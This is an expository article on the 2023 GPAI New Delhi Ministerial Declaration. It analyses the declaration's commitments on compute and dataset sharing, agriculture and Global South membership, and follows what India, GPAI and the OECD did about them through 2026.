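# Inclusive AI and Global South commitments in the 2023 GPAI New Delhi Declaration

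## What GPAI was in 2023 and what India wanted from it

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an intergovernmental body in which governments and independent experts work on the responsible use of artificial intelligence. On 13 December 2023, its ministers met in New Delhi and approved a declaration. They supported an Indian plan to widen access to computing power and datasets, made sustainable agriculture a new priority, and promised to pursue a more diverse membership, especially among low- and middle-income countries. India was about to begin a year as chair, a role it had sought as one of the largest developing economies.

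### A partnership of volunteers

France and Canada led the effort to create GPAI, which grew out of the 2018 and 2019 summits of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. Fourteen countries and the European Union launched it on 15 June 2020. The *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) committed them to supporting AI that respects human rights and "shared democratic values". India and Mexico were the only founding countries that were not rich. China did not join, and The Quint, an Indian news site, reported that some observers saw the coalition as a way to counter Chinese influence.

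GPAI had 25 members by late 2022. At a meeting in Tokyo that November, ministers welcomed Argentina, Senegal, Serbia and Türkiye (GPAI, 2022), which brought the total to 29. Indian official notices often give the total as 29 member countries, but the members were 28 countries and the European Union.

GPAI's members shared a written commitment to the OECD AI Principles, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly wealthy economies, adopted in May 2019. Under the principles, those who build and run AI systems should respect human rights and fairness, be open about how the systems work, keep them safe and answer for the results, all in the service of inclusive growth. A second set of recommendations, for governments, includes considering investment in open datasets and fostering access to digital infrastructure and to ways of sharing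 data and knowledge. These two recommendations are close to what India later proposed, but neither obliges one country to share anything with another.

GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), which were in force when the ministers met in New Delhi, put a council of all members at the top. The council met once a year at ministerial level and three times a year at working level. It voted only when a member objected to a proposal, which then usually needed a two-thirds majority to pass. Below the council, a steering committee of six government representatives and six experts linked the two groups. One of the six government seats belonged to an emerging or developing country.

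Experts did most of GPAI's work. In 2023, 150 of them served unpaid and as individuals in four working groups: responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Two expert support centres, in Montreal and Paris, gave them staff and organised their meetings, and Japan was proposing a third in Tokyo. According to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023), the groups delivered 18 projects that year. The experts also conceded that too few countries were represented among them, "especially middle-low-income countries". One reason was that member governments nominated the experts and many members were European, so many experts were too.

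GPAI membership created no legally binding rights or obligations, and the rules steered the partnership towards applied projects rather than drafting high-level norms. Ministers could expel a member by a two-thirds vote, but only after a review of whether it was living up to the shared values, not for failing to deliver a project. GPAI also had little money. Members funded the secretariat, which the OECD hosted, through voluntary contributions in equal shares, while Canada and France supplied the basic budget for projects. A common fund for projects was still being set up. A ministerial promise to share computing power would therefore need some government to volunteer the machines or money.

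### Who held the chair

Three members led the council at any time, in staggered one-year terms: an Incoming Support Chair, a Lead Chair and an Outgoing Support Chair. In 2023 Japan was Lead Chair, India was Incoming Support Chair and France was Outgoing Support Chair. India became Lead Chair for 2024.

In November 2022, India won the election for incoming chair with more than two-thirds of first-preference votes. Much of the press coverage wrongly described it as taking over the chair itself. Swarajya, an Indian magazine, reported after the Tokyo meeting that India had "assumed the chair for 2023". Outlook Business' *India To Take Over Chair Of Global Partnership On AI For 2022-23* (2022) made a similar claim and attributed it to India's IT ministry. Singal (2022), in *India to assume the Chair of Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that India would take over from France,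 but listed Japan as Lead Chair a few paragraphs later.

The timing of the summits added to the confusion. Yoichi Iida, the Japanese official who spoke for the Lead Chair, explained in October 2023 that a country hosts the annual summit on the first day of its tenure. Japan had done so in Tokyo in November 2022. India was therefore still the incoming chair when it prepared the New Delhi summit, and PMIndia's *PM to inaugurate the annual Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) summit* (2023), a notice from the prime minister's website, states India's role correctly. The 2023 declaration came at the start of India's year as Lead Chair, so its passages about Indian plans are statements of intent.

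Under GPAI's rules, the Incoming Support Chair, though a junior post, proposes the themes that the expert groups will take up the following year. The chair first consults the other two chairs and draws on the experts' suggestions, and the council then decides. India could therefore propose its priorities a year before it took the lead.

### Compute, datasets and the countries short of them

In AI, compute means processing power. An AI model learns by repeatedly adjusting a very large number of internal values until its output fits the examples it is trained on. The arithmetic runs mostly on specialised chips called graphics processing units (GPUs), often thousands at once. Engineers measure the work in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour, so a thousand GPUs running continuously for thirty days supply 720,000 GPU-hours. Running a finished model also takes compute, though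 far less for each answer than training took, and the company behind the model usually supplies it from its own data centres.

A dataset is the collection of examples a model learns from, such as text, recorded speech, labelled medical scans or photographs of diseased crops. Models tend to do badly on what their data leave out. Language is an obvious case for India. Kavita Bhatia of the Indian IT ministry spoke of 22 languages and more than a thousand dialects when she presented the country's plans in October 2023 at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual United Nations meeting (IGF 2023, rough transcript). Developers have little to train on in languages with little digital text or speech.

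A country short of both resources can still use AI, but building it is harder. A clinic with an internet connection can query a chatbot that a foreign company trained and runs. Abhishek Singh, the Indian official who became the main spokesperson for the country's GPAI plans, gave detecting tuberculosis or cancer as an example of what a country might want to build. To build such a tool for its own hospitals, a country needs suitable scans, specialists to label them and enough GPU-hours for training. Adapting a model that someone else has released can take far less compute, but the country still needs some, as well as data that resemble its own patients. A country without these must use tools built elsewhere, which cover only the languages and diseases their developers chose.

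Data and compute also raise different problems when countries try to share them. Many researchers can use the same dataset at once, and the main obstacles are privacy, ownership and the labour of preparing it. When one laboratory uses a GPU-hour, nobody else can use it, so someone always has to pay for shared compute.

Singh complained at the forum that AI technology was concentrated in a few companies and a few nations. Alan Paic, who headed GPAI's secretariat, likewise said that research and development was concentrated in a few large private companies, while the public sector lagged far behind and governments spent their money separately. He wanted governments to pool data and compute. India's case rested on the gap between countries, whereas Paic's remedy would help a public laboratory in France as much as one in Senegal.

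"Global South" is a loose political name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. Indian officials used it freely, but the ministers did not use it in the 2023 declaration. They wrote of "low and middle-income countries", which the World Bank classifies by national income per person. The two groups differ. Serbia is a middle-income country in Europe, while Saudi Arabia is a high-income country that is often counted as part of the Global South.

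### India's aims before the summit

India had campaigned for the chair as one of the biggest economies of the Global South, according to Digital India's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, a government page. But in India's first message to the other members, given by video to the Tokyo meeting, the junior IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, mostly urged them to work on common rules for data governance and the prevention of harm to users.

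The same week, Singh, who ran the government's digital programme, Digital India, promised "a greater involvement of the global south" in a television interview that Swarajya quoted. He said India would ensure that the concerns of developing countries were put on a par with those of developed ones. The promise was ambitious because the partnership had until then relied, as the magazine observed, on the leadership and resources of countries such as Canada, France and Japan.

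India's first practical step was to organise a modest series of "convenings" in 2023, GPAI's word for meetings of officials and experts on one theme. The first took place on 1 June. ORF (2023), a commentary from the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in New Delhi, described the purpose as making GPAI's output better known and letting its experts present their work to member countries. By October India had held three, on data governance, commercialisation and responsible AI, and a fourth on the future of work was still to come. Bhatia said the organisers also wanted companies to explain what they hoped to get from GPAI. An incoming chair could arrange such meetings, and they could make the experts' work more visible, but they did not provide chips or data.

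According to the same commentary, GPAI had only four members from the Global South and, despite expressing interest in having more, had taken no concrete steps to add them since the Tokyo meeting. The commentary also described the chair as an opportunity for India, which had its own ambitions, to establish itself as an AI superpower.

By autumn the Indian programme was more specific. *India-GPAI Session Proposal for IGF 2023* (Singh, 2023) requested a slot at the Internet Governance Forum for Bhatia to explain how GPAI could become more inclusive and "its outputs more relevant for the Global South". The session took place on 11 October, two months before the summit. Bhatia told the audience that India wanted more members, wider use of GPAI's finished work, and fair access to compute, data, algorithms, software and testbeds (facilities for trying systems out) for countries that lacked them.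 Singh named the theme India was introducing, collaborative AI for global partnership, and proposed a shared compute infrastructure and shared datasets for research. In return, India could offer the digital identity and payment systems it had built, which serve hundreds of millions of people, and Singh suggested that jointly developed solutions could be made available for other countries to copy.

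Bhatia's boldest idea was that GPAI should become for AI what the World Health Organization is for health, the place to go for information, standards and frameworks. The WHO had 194 member states in 2023 and can adopt health regulations that bind them. GPAI had 29 members and bound none of them, and its own rules discouraged it from writing norms. To follow the WHO model, India would have had to expand GPAI's membership and change its mandate.

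During questions from the floor, a speaker from Peru asked what a country had to do to join. Paic replied that applications for 2023 had closed and the next round would open in 2024. A Slovak official, whose government was considering membership, asked how far non-members could take part in New Delhi. The official was told that non-members were welcome at the side events, but that the ministerial and other formal meetings were for members only.

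Before the ministers met, GPAI's experts had also backed the idea of pooling compute. At a workshop in Montreal in late September, 80 participants from 18 countries proposed 44 initiatives for GPAI. The experts drew five future projects from the workshop and listed "Coordinating Compute Access" first. None of the five had funding. The experts wrote in the GPAI annual report that the projects needed money beyond what Canada and France provided, and invited any interested member to adopt one.

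### Four texts with similar names

New Delhi has lent its name to several international texts that deal with AI, and they are easy to confuse.

| Date | Text | Who issued it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | G20 New Delhi Leaders' Declaration | Leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that India chaired that year |
| 13 December 2023 | GPAI Ministerial Declaration (the 2023 declaration) | Ministers of GPAI's 29 members |
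| July 2024 | GPAI New Delhi Declaration | GPAI members, at a second New Delhi meeting |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit declaration | Participants in a wider summit that India hosted |

The G20 text covers the world economy, and AI is one subject among many. GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) cites the G20 text as a separate document to which GPAI had contributed. Readers soon conflated the two. For example, *Building upon the Global Partnership on AI Ministerial Declaration New Delhi 2023* (Anand, 2023), a message to a research-data forum six days after the GPAI text appeared, presented the December summit as building on the G20 declaration.

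Readers are more likely to confuse the two GPAI texts. In its history of AI policy, the OECD uses "the New Delhi Declaration" for the July 2024 text, which accompanied the merger of GPAI with the OECD's own AI work. In that text, GPAI (2024), members call the earlier one the "New Delhi 2023 GPAI Ministerial Declaration", and using that name is the safest way to tell them apart. The AI Impact Summit of February 2026 was not a GPAI event, although GPAI's council met alongside it and the council's co-chairs issued their own summary statement, GPAI (2026).

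## What the declaration says, and what was said about it

The 2023 declaration is two pages long and has fourteen numbered paragraphs. In it, GPAI's ministers restated their values, praised Japan's year as Lead Chair and noted the work of other summits. Five paragraphs relate to inclusion, and the ministers committed themselves more firmly in some than in others.

| Paragraph | Subject | What the ministers do | Whom they name |
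|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Access to resources for AI | "acknowledge the need" | "societies" |
| 7 | Compute, datasets and other resources | "support the intention of India" | GPAI members |
| 8 | Skills, infrastructure and governance | "support the development" | Low and middle-income countries, among others |
| 9 | Sustainable agriculture | "embrace" it as a priority | Workers in the agricultural supply chain |
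| 14 | Membership | "reaffirm our commitment" | Low and middle-income countries |

Paragraph 6 is mostly about the risks of AI, from misinformation to unemployment. Near its end, the ministers acknowledged a need for equitable access to resources, which "must be considered, accounted for, or addressed" if societies are to benefit from AI and build competitive products of their own. This is the only "must" in the text, and the "or" weakens it because a government could comply by considering the matter and doing nothing more. Still, the ministers wrote of societies building AI as well as benefiting from it. India had argued for this, and it goes further than offering poorer countries the use of finished tools.

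### Paragraph 7, clause by clause

The declaration covers the Indian plan for sharing compute and data in one 65-word sentence in paragraph 7. Each clause limits the sentence's scope, so it falls short of an agreement to share computing power, though a quick reader could mistake it for one.

The passage opens with "We support the intention of India", so the ministers backed another government's plan without committing themselves to any of the work. GPAI's ministers had used similar wording in Tokyo in 2022, when they supported "the intention of Japan" to promote a resilient society through AI, so the phrase looks like a courtesy to the next Lead Chair. India gained more from it than Japan, whose sentence named no resources, but the ministers supported India's intention "as Lead Chair for 2024", which is a one-year post.

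The collaboration is to take place "among GPAI Members", which included Senegal but not Kenya or Bangladesh. Before the summit, Singh had raised the idea of India opening the results to other countries. The ministers neither asked India to do this nor forbade it.

Paragraph 7 relies on "supporting projects", a term GPAI interpreted broadly. Under its *Terms of Reference*, experts could collect existing research, compare good practices, build a dataset or develop a tool. The examples do not include supplying computing power. A report on how countries share supercomputers would therefore satisfy paragraph 7 as well as a bank of GPUs would. Funding for projects was optional, and if a company offered a large block of GPU-hours through one of the expert support centres, a single member's objection would stop it.

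The projects also only have to be "aimed at promoting equitable access". The ministers did not define "equitable", so it could mean free machines, discounted machines or a place in a queue to use them.

The last clause requires compliance with intellectual property and data protection law. Members already have to obey those laws, so the clause adds no new restriction, but it rules out a more ambitious reading in which governments would loosen the rules so that poorer countries could use protected software or health records. The clause matters far more for datasets, algorithms and software than for compute, because computing time is not copyrighted work or personal data.

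Suppose a laboratory in Dakar wants 50,000 GPU-hours to train a model that recognises crop diseases. It could not apply for them under paragraph 7, because the ministers set up no pool of machines and no office to allocate them. Its best route would be to interest GPAI's experts in a project, wait for the council to approve it in the annual work plan, and hope that a government or company then volunteered the machines. A laboratory in Nairobi would find this harder because Kenya was not a GPAI member, but one of its researchers could apply to join the experts, who did not have to come from member countries.

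The declaration contains no offer of computing access from any member, but *GPAI Summit 2023*, a digest by the coaching firm Vajiram & Ravi for candidates in India's civil-service exams, listed "access to computing capabilities from member nations" among the gains for India.

### Skills, farming and membership

Low and middle-income countries first appear in paragraph 8, where the ministers supported developing the skills, infrastructure, policies and governance that countries need to use AI well, "including among low and middle-income countries". They did not restrict this support to GPAI members, so it reaches further than paragraph 7, and "infrastructure" could cover compute. But they did not say who would develop any of it, and they wrote only of leveraging AI, after writing in paragraph 6 of building it. Oddly, they listed specific resources only for members, and mentioned the countries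 that most need those resources only in general terms.

The ministers were firmer on farming, embracing AI for sustainable agriculture "as a new thematic priority for GPAI". They had the power to do this because the partnership's rules let ministers approve the themes that its expert groups took up. They attached the broad goals of higher yields, better soil, more resilience to drought and flooding, and the empowerment of workers in the supply chain. Much of the wording follows target 2.4 of the UN Sustainable Development Goals, which governments adopted in 2015, but the ministers left out the target's 2030 deadline.

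The declaration makes sustainable agriculture a thematic priority but does not do the same for resource-sharing. It mentions "collaborative AI for global partnership" only in lower case, as a description of what India would promote. India's IT ministry, MeitY, later described the outcome differently. Its *Report on GPAI Sustainable Agriculture Convening* says that India proposed two new thematic areas at the summit, Sustainable Agriculture and Collaborative AI for Global Partnership, and that both "were included in the GPAI agenda". The ministry may be right about the second, because the council could have approved it in a separate decision, and "agenda" is a looser word than "thematic priority". But this is India's account, and the OECD (2025) posted the report online with a disclaimer that the opinions were the authors' own and did not necessarily reflect GPAI's official views.

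The verbs show what the members agreed to, but not why. A government that wanted to protect its chips may have resisted a stronger word than "support", or the Indian drafters may have asked for no more than Japan had received the year before.

In paragraph 14, the ministers reaffirmed their commitment to seeking a more varied group of members, with "a particular focus" on low and middle-income countries that the Tokyo declaration lacks. Commitment is a stronger word than support, and the ministers could admit members by themselves. But they committed only to pursuing new members, without setting a number or changing the entry rules. An applicant still had to endorse the OECD AI Principles, and the council would still assess its record on responsible AI and the level of AI expertise in its region. The rules required the council to allow for regional differences, which might soften that test,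 but it was still hardest for the countries the ministers said they wanted. Unless the council made an exception, every member also paid an equal share of the secretariat's budget, so Senegal owed as much as the United States.

The ministers said they focused on poorer countries because this would bring a range of expertise, views and experience to GPAI. They did not say what the newcomers would get in return.

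### The minister's briefing

Many of the first press reports relied on a briefing that Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's junior IT minister, gave on the day of the vote. Rediff Money's *Global Partnership on AI Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023), a news agency story, has the fullest quotations. Chandrasekhar said the declaration promised collaboration to create "applications of AI in healthcare, agriculture and many other areas". He also said GPAI would focus on "including countries from Global South" and on making the benefits of AI available to everyone in the world.

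Neither "Global South" nor healthcare appears in the official text. The absence of "Global South" is partly a matter of vocabulary. The text and Chandrasekhar's remarks differ more on who benefits. He spoke of all the people of the world, while the ministers had limited the collaboration on compute and data to GPAI's members.

Nothing in the declaration corresponds to healthcare, though the summit did discuss it. India Education Diary's *Three-Day GPAI Summit concluded today at Bharat Mandapam!* (2023), which reads like an official press release, describes a session on AI and global health. It also reports that Prime Minister Narendra Modi mentioned healthcare, agriculture and education when he spoke about India's own AI programme. Chandrasekhar may have conflated India's plans, the summit's discussions and what the ministers agreed.

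The claim then spread to India TV (2023), which listed more AI applications "in critical areas like healthcare and agriculture" among the declaration's key points. India Education Diary went further, stating that "countries agreed to create applications of AI in healthcare". The same article lists ten outcomes of the summit, including that India "shines" as a global hub for AI innovation, but the list omits the agriculture priority, the plan for sharing resources and the promise on membership.

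Jain (2023), in *GPAI adopts New Delhi declaration on artificial intelligence*, reported that the Deccan Herald could not obtain the declaration before publication. The article describes three broad themes (collaboration, governance and inclusivity), but the official version has no such headings. Jain also reported that Senegal had joined the steering committee. That would have been a real gain for an African member, but the declaration does not mention it, and GPAI's rules already reserved a seat for such a country. The Assam Tribune (2023) did have the text and printed much of paragraphs 7 and 8 directly after the minister's remark about healthcare, so its readers could compare the two.

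Chandrasekhar also wanted "definitive, granular regulations" in place by the time GPAI countries met in Korea the following year, according to Firstpost's *GPAI 2023* (2023). In the declaration, the ministers agreed only to keep working "within our respective jurisdictions", with regulation "as appropriate". The council adopted its two 2024 texts in New Delhi and Belgrade, not Korea, according to OECD's *GPAI Declarations*.

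Parts of the briefing were inflated, but the declaration partly supports his claim that it would put GPAI "at the front and centre" of shaping AI. The ministers committed themselves to the more modest aim of making GPAI "a nodal initiative that plays a key role".

### What a non-binding text is worth

The ministers named no sum of money, deadline or body to carry out the work, and they set no targets, such as a number of GPU-hours or new members. India came closest to being responsible, but only for its year as Lead Chair. The ministers commended the 2023 innovation workshop for making GPAI more visible but did not take up the project on compute access that the experts had drawn from it and listed first.

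A number would not have been enforceable anyway, since GPAI membership created no legal obligations. Any value the 2023 declaration has is political. Governments sign enough non-binding texts that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, is drafting conclusions about them. Fife (2026) presented five draft conclusions on "non-legally binding international agreements" to the commission in June 2026. According to ICLRC, a legal research centre in Moscow, the conclusions are meant to help states tell such agreements from treaties, not to make them binding.

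The best argument for the declaration is that the United States, Japan and the European Union all accepted equitable access to compute as a proper aim for GPAI. The vote was unanimous, although GPAI's rules would have let twenty of the 29 members outvote the other nine. India might have won stronger wording with such a majority, but GPAI could not force anyone to share chips or data, so a promise that the owners of the chips had voted against would have been useless.

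The need for unanimity can keep disputed wording out of a declaration, which is easier to see in the record of a later meeting. GPAI (2025) published a summary of the council's discussion in Belgrade in December 2024, when members were settling that year's second declaration. Someone suggested adding a reference to UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. The chair left it out because the members were "not fully aligned", although GPAI's ministers had reaffirmed the same recommendation in July. One member asked for the removal of the repeated word "we". Members this attentive to wording probably chose "support the intention of" deliberately in the New Delhi declaration, although this record concerns a different text and a larger membership.

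As chair, India could also cite the agreed text when it invited other governments to a meeting or proposed a project, since those governments had approved the wording. MeitY did this in its report on the agriculture meeting of April 2024, which opens by repeating paragraph 7 almost word for word, including the limits on intellectual property and data protection.

Some of the subjects also stayed on GPAI's agenda after India's year. The ministerial declaration from Belgrade (GPAI, 2024) listed sustainable agriculture among its continuing topics, along with ways to bridge global AI divides in "infrastructure, data, resources". Serbia and Slovakia were leading the partnership by then, so this was no longer just a courtesy to India. However, the ministers were now promising analysis and best practices on these topics, while India had wanted access to the resources themselves.

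At the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, ninety countries, including China and Russia, endorsed a declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). On access to AI resources, they agreed only to "take note of" a charter that they called voluntary and non-binding. The word "support" in the 2023 declaration is stronger, which helps India's case for working through a small group of like-minded governments. However, the ministers in 2023 were supporting an intention, whereas the charter was a finished framework.

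DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), an analysis from a research group at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, faults the 2026 text for lacking specific commitments. Much the same complaint could be made about the 2023 declaration. The analysis allows that earlier AI summits were not designed to produce binding standards either. They aimed at practical results, such as the AI Safety Institute that Britain set up around its Bletchley summit in 2023, or the philanthropic pledges at the French summit in 2025. Practical results are a fairer test for GPAI than enforceability, but the 2023 declaration did not meet that test on the day, since the ministers announced neither an institution nor a pledge of money. Its wording cannot settle whether practical results followed, because governments can share computing resources they never promised or neglect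 priorities they endorsed.

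## What was done after the summit, 2024 to 2026

India spent much of its year as Lead Chair holding meetings on the themes it had proposed. It started with farming, the only one of these themes that ministers had made a priority in the 2023 declaration.

### Farming and health

MeitY held an online consultation with Indian researchers, technology organisations and non-profits on 26 March 2024 and an online global meeting on 3 April, which drew 95 people from 24 countries. At least eleven other GPAI members took part in the global meeting, including Senegal and the United States, and some speakers worked in countries outside the partnership, such as Kenya, Malaysia and Azerbaijan. In paragraph 7, the ministers had confined collaboration on compute and data to members, but India invited a wider group.

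The participants split into three groups for 40 minutes to discuss crop productivity, market access and finance, and climate-resilient farming. Many of the problems they listed concerned data. Smallholders had little incentive to collect or share it, and developers struggled to get datasets tied to precise locations. Governments and companies also lacked effective partnerships for supplying "AI-ready" data, meaning data already cleaned, labelled and consistently formatted. Participants also said that agencies and countries were duplicating one another's work.

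India proposed a shared repository of AI solutions to reduce duplication, and MeitY called it a key objective of the meeting. Partners abroad could add to the repository, which would link the farming theme to Collaborative AI for Global Partnership (CAIGP). A ministry in Senegal, for example, might have used it to find an existing crop-disease model. The repository would also have cost far less than a bank of GPUs. But MeitY did not name a host or an opening date, and GPAI appears never to have built it. GPAI members did not mention it in either of their 2024 declarations or in their council statement of February 2026.

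India returned to the subject at a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July 2024, where much of the farming session concerned Indian systems. Sai Gole, co-founder of the farm-advice company BharatAgri, said that one model had taken 20 scientists four years and cost $2 million to $3 million, for just four datasets. At that price, sharing data would save a poorer country a great deal, but a company that has paid for the work has good reason not to share it.

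The 2023 declaration did not cover health, although the minister's briefing that year had. India held a meeting on health and AI on 3 July 2024, after a domestic consultation a month earlier. Officials called global health "a thematic priority for GPAI" in MeitY's *GPAI Convening on Global Health and AI* (2024). Panellists warned that models from rich countries may fail where disease patterns and health systems differ, and wanted clinics to start by moving from paper to digital records. They also recommended open-source models, regular audits and comprehensive health datasets. MeitY recorded no budget, deadline or responsible body for these proposals. GPAI's ministers did not include health in their list of continuing topics that December.

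### The session on compute and datasets

The CAIGP session, also on 3 July, had the most concrete task. According to the summit agenda from IndiaAI (2024), the government's AI programme, participants were to identify "institutional mechanisms" for widening access to AI resources through GPAI and decide who should do what. Such a mechanism could be a fund, an office that allocates GPU-hours or a contract with a cloud company.

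The panel included staff of Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, all of which sell chips or computing time. The organisers' report, which GPAI posted online, records no offer of chips or computing time. According to the report, the speakers disagreed about who should widen access. Anirudh Suri, an investor, wanted companies with computing resources to open them to researchers and startups in the Global South. Jaya Jagdish of AMD looked to government support and public investment, while Annabelle Lee of Amazon emphasised skills, policy and better use of existing infrastructure more.

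They also differed on what the resources were for. Suri argued that countries without competitive AI industries would have no say when others wrote the rules. Kalika Bali, a Microsoft researcher, replied in effect that a project can succeed without being globally competitive, and gave India's digital identity system as an example. A country's goals greatly affect how much compute it needs, because a diagnostic tool for its own hospitals takes a tiny fraction of what a leading AI laboratory uses.

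Mathieu Marcotte, who represented GPAI's support centre in Montreal, said that governments agreed on solutions and then failed to carry them out. He attributed this to political unwillingness and too little support for developing countries, and suggested starting with very small local projects. Rudra Chaudhuri of Carnegie India, a think tank, doubted that anyone had yet settled the agenda.

The organisers recorded no agreed mechanism. In their list of outcomes, they repeated the session's purpose from the agenda almost word for word in the past tense, writing that it "brought together" members, experts and companies "to identify mechanisms". Their summary of the session also includes a list of topics that they used verbatim for a different session on India's own infrastructure.

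Reports like this are good evidence that a meeting took place, and of who spoke and what the hosts wanted from it. They are much weaker evidence of agreement, because the hosts paraphrase the speeches and have good reason to leave out a refusal. Attendance figures also don't show whether anyone acted afterwards. GPAI's delegates and experts also met in private in New Delhi and may have agreed to more there, but nothing in their declaration suggests that they did.

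In March 2024 the Indian government approved a $1.25 billion national AI programme, which included money for domestic compute. Eight of the summit's twelve side events had been about Indian plans.

### The merger with the OECD

At the same summit, GPAI's ministers changed the body through which India had hoped to share resources. Under the terms published by GPAI (2024), all OECD and GPAI members now belong to one integrated partnership, which keeps GPAI's name and is based on the OECD AI Principles. Members take part "on equal footing", so India, which is not an OECD member, has the same standing as OECD members such as France. The ministers also decided to merge the two organisations' expert groups and to use consensus when admitting new members and setting work priorities.

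In the July declaration, the governments recalled their pledge, made less than seven months earlier, to strengthen GPAI's "unique and independent identity". Three paragraphs later, they announced the merger. They also repeated their commitment to seeking low- and middle-income members, but did not mention compute, datasets or agriculture. The closest they came was a general reference to bridging digital divides. The text was mainly about GPAI's structure, which may explain the omission, but it also named the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and India was both chair and host.

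Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, argued for the merger in a foreword to the GPAI summit report. He wrote that no country could work out the responsible use of AI in isolation, and that the enlarged partnership would welcome developing and emerging economies. Jerry Sheehan, an OECD director, said the partnership could draw on 44 countries, about 250 experts from GPAI and 400 to 500 from the OECD, and a database of AI policies from more than 70 jurisdictions. GPAI's dependence on voluntary contributions was also a financial argument for the merger.

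The first objection is that 38 of the 44 countries were OECD members. The consensus rule also makes new projects harder to start. It used to take ten of the 29 members to block most proposals, but now a single government can block a compute-sharing scheme or turn away an applicant. The rule protects India from being outvoted by richer countries, but it does little to help India get other governments to do something new.

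India seems to have kept open the option of a new organisation. On the second day of the summit, it hosted a closed meeting of Global South countries, whose agenda included "the possibility of creating a new multilateral organisation" to give them a voice. Delegates from nine countries took part, of which only Brazil and Senegal belonged to GPAI. Sushil Pal, an Indian IT official, complained that discussions of AI took the perspective of the Global North. Namibia's envoy supported a new body for the South, Morocco preferred a global one, and Malaysia wanted to make better use of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. S. Krishnan, the senior official at MeitY, however, talked about bringing more of these countries into GPAI.

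### What GPAI did next

The new arrangement was still unsettled five months after the merger. In the Belgrade declaration of 4 December 2024, GPAI ministers confirmed the body's official name "to remove any ongoing uncertainty" and supported Serbia's continued effort to reach consensus on the new model. They kept farming on the agenda and thanked India for making GPAI more visible through its online meetings. This was a modest achievement for India's government, which had wanted to share computing power.

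Singapore and South Korea were chairing the council when it met in New Delhi in February 2026. Their summary (GPAI, 2026) listed the priorities that ministers had highlighted, including a study of AI's effects on agriculture and new live data on compute capacity. Better data could show which countries are short of GPUs and by how much, and so strengthen the case for sharing GPUs, but the summary included no plan to share them.

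The AI Policy Toolkit, another of those priorities, appeared in June 2026 as a website that helps governments plan their AI policies. An official picks one of six policy areas and records which measures the country has in place or under way. The Toolkit then lists the gaps and uses AI to find examples from other governments' policy documents. One area covers energy, connectivity and compute, and another covers data, including datasets in local languages.

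*The OECD AI Policy Toolkit* (2026), an article on the OECD's AI site, describes the toolkit's launch from Costa Rica's point of view. It praises the workshops in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia that shaped the toolkit's design. It thanks eight other governments and organisations, including Japan, Italy and the French Development Agency, but not India.

*Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*, the Toolkit's technical documentation, describes the limits of the first version. The designers did not test the whole system with users before release, and none of their 14 interview sessions was with an official in Africa. They still lack enough examples from lower-income countries and from outside the OECD. The search puts examples from the user's own region first, so an African ministry may have to look through those from other regions to find useful ones. The Toolkit has no farming module yet,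 although the designers plan one on individual sectors.

The Toolkit can, at best, indirectly help a laboratory in Dakar that needs GPU-hours. Senegal's government could use it to learn how others built national computing facilities, but would still have to pay for its own. The OECD's site still offered the Toolkit in November 2026, when it published *From dialogue to delivery*, an article on AI governance in Southeast Asia.

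Work on agriculture was even less advanced. *AI for inclusive and resilient agri-food systems*, published on the same site in June 2026, grew out of a session that the Netherlands and the OECD held in New Delhi that February. It identifies data as the most consistent barrier to using AI in farming, much as MeitY's participants had in April 2024. It suggests that GPAI "could take next steps" by examining where AI is delivering results on farms, and that countries could share farm tools through an existing OECD catalogue. The article gives its authors' opinions rather than GPAI's plans, but these suggestions make it unlikely that GPAI had already done such work or that the repository of 2024 existed.

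### Sharing resources outside GPAI

India took the more ambitious idea of sharing the resources themselves to the AI Impact Summit of February 2026. A working group on "democratizing AI resources" first met online on 6 November 2025, according to the Government of India's *Administrative Circular for the 1st Virtual Meeting* (2025). Saurabh Garg, a senior Indian official, chaired it with Kenya and Egypt, neither of which had been a GPAI member in 2023. More than 30 countries took part, according to Singh and Garg (2026) in the Carnegie India podcast *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?*

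The group proposed a platform called Maitri, the Hindi word for friendship, which also stands for Multi-Stakeholder AI for Trusted and Resilient Infrastructure. Garg explained it at a summit session on 20 February, recorded in *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026) by the news service Digital Watch. Countries would use the platform to find and share computing capacity, open-source models and any datasets their laws allowed them to release. The aim was to use idle machines and make it cheaper to arrange access to them. Countries could adopt only the parts they wanted and would not have to contribute anything.

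Maitri resembles CAIGP without the restriction to GPAI members, and it was at least a named design, which the 2024 session had not produced. Its standing is less clear, because Singh and Garg present it as one of the group's two key outcomes, but the participating governments did not name it in the summit declaration. None of the dozen summit documents on IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* page has Maitri in its title. The podcast's notes describe the other outcome, the charter on access to AI resources, as "adopted" in the declaration, but governments only took note of it there. Garg said that the real work was just beginning.

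The Global AI Impact Commons is a separate initiative to help countries copy AI applications that have worked elsewhere. Governments took note of it as a voluntary initiative in the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs. It is the closest successor to the 2024 farming repository and covers more subjects, but it would share working examples rather than computing power.

Other speakers at Garg's session doubted that countries could share compute in practice. Shaun Seow, head of the Philanthropy Asia Alliance, a donor network, said it would not work between India and Indonesia because signals would take 50 to 100 milliseconds to cross the 10,000 kilometres between them. New Delhi and Jakarta are about 5,000 kilometres apart. The delay would badly slow the training of a single model on GPUs split between the two countries, because the GPUs have to exchange results constantly.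 It would make no difference to a laboratory that sends its data to a single distant data centre and collects the finished model days later.

Seow's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Indonesia requires some data to stay in the country, so a hospital there might be unable to send its scans to an Indian data centre even if GPUs were available. Garg had said that Maitri would respect national laws, which avoids a legal conflict but leaves the hospital without the compute. Seow suggested instead that startups and charities negotiate together for lower prices from cloud companies, with donors paying part of the bill.

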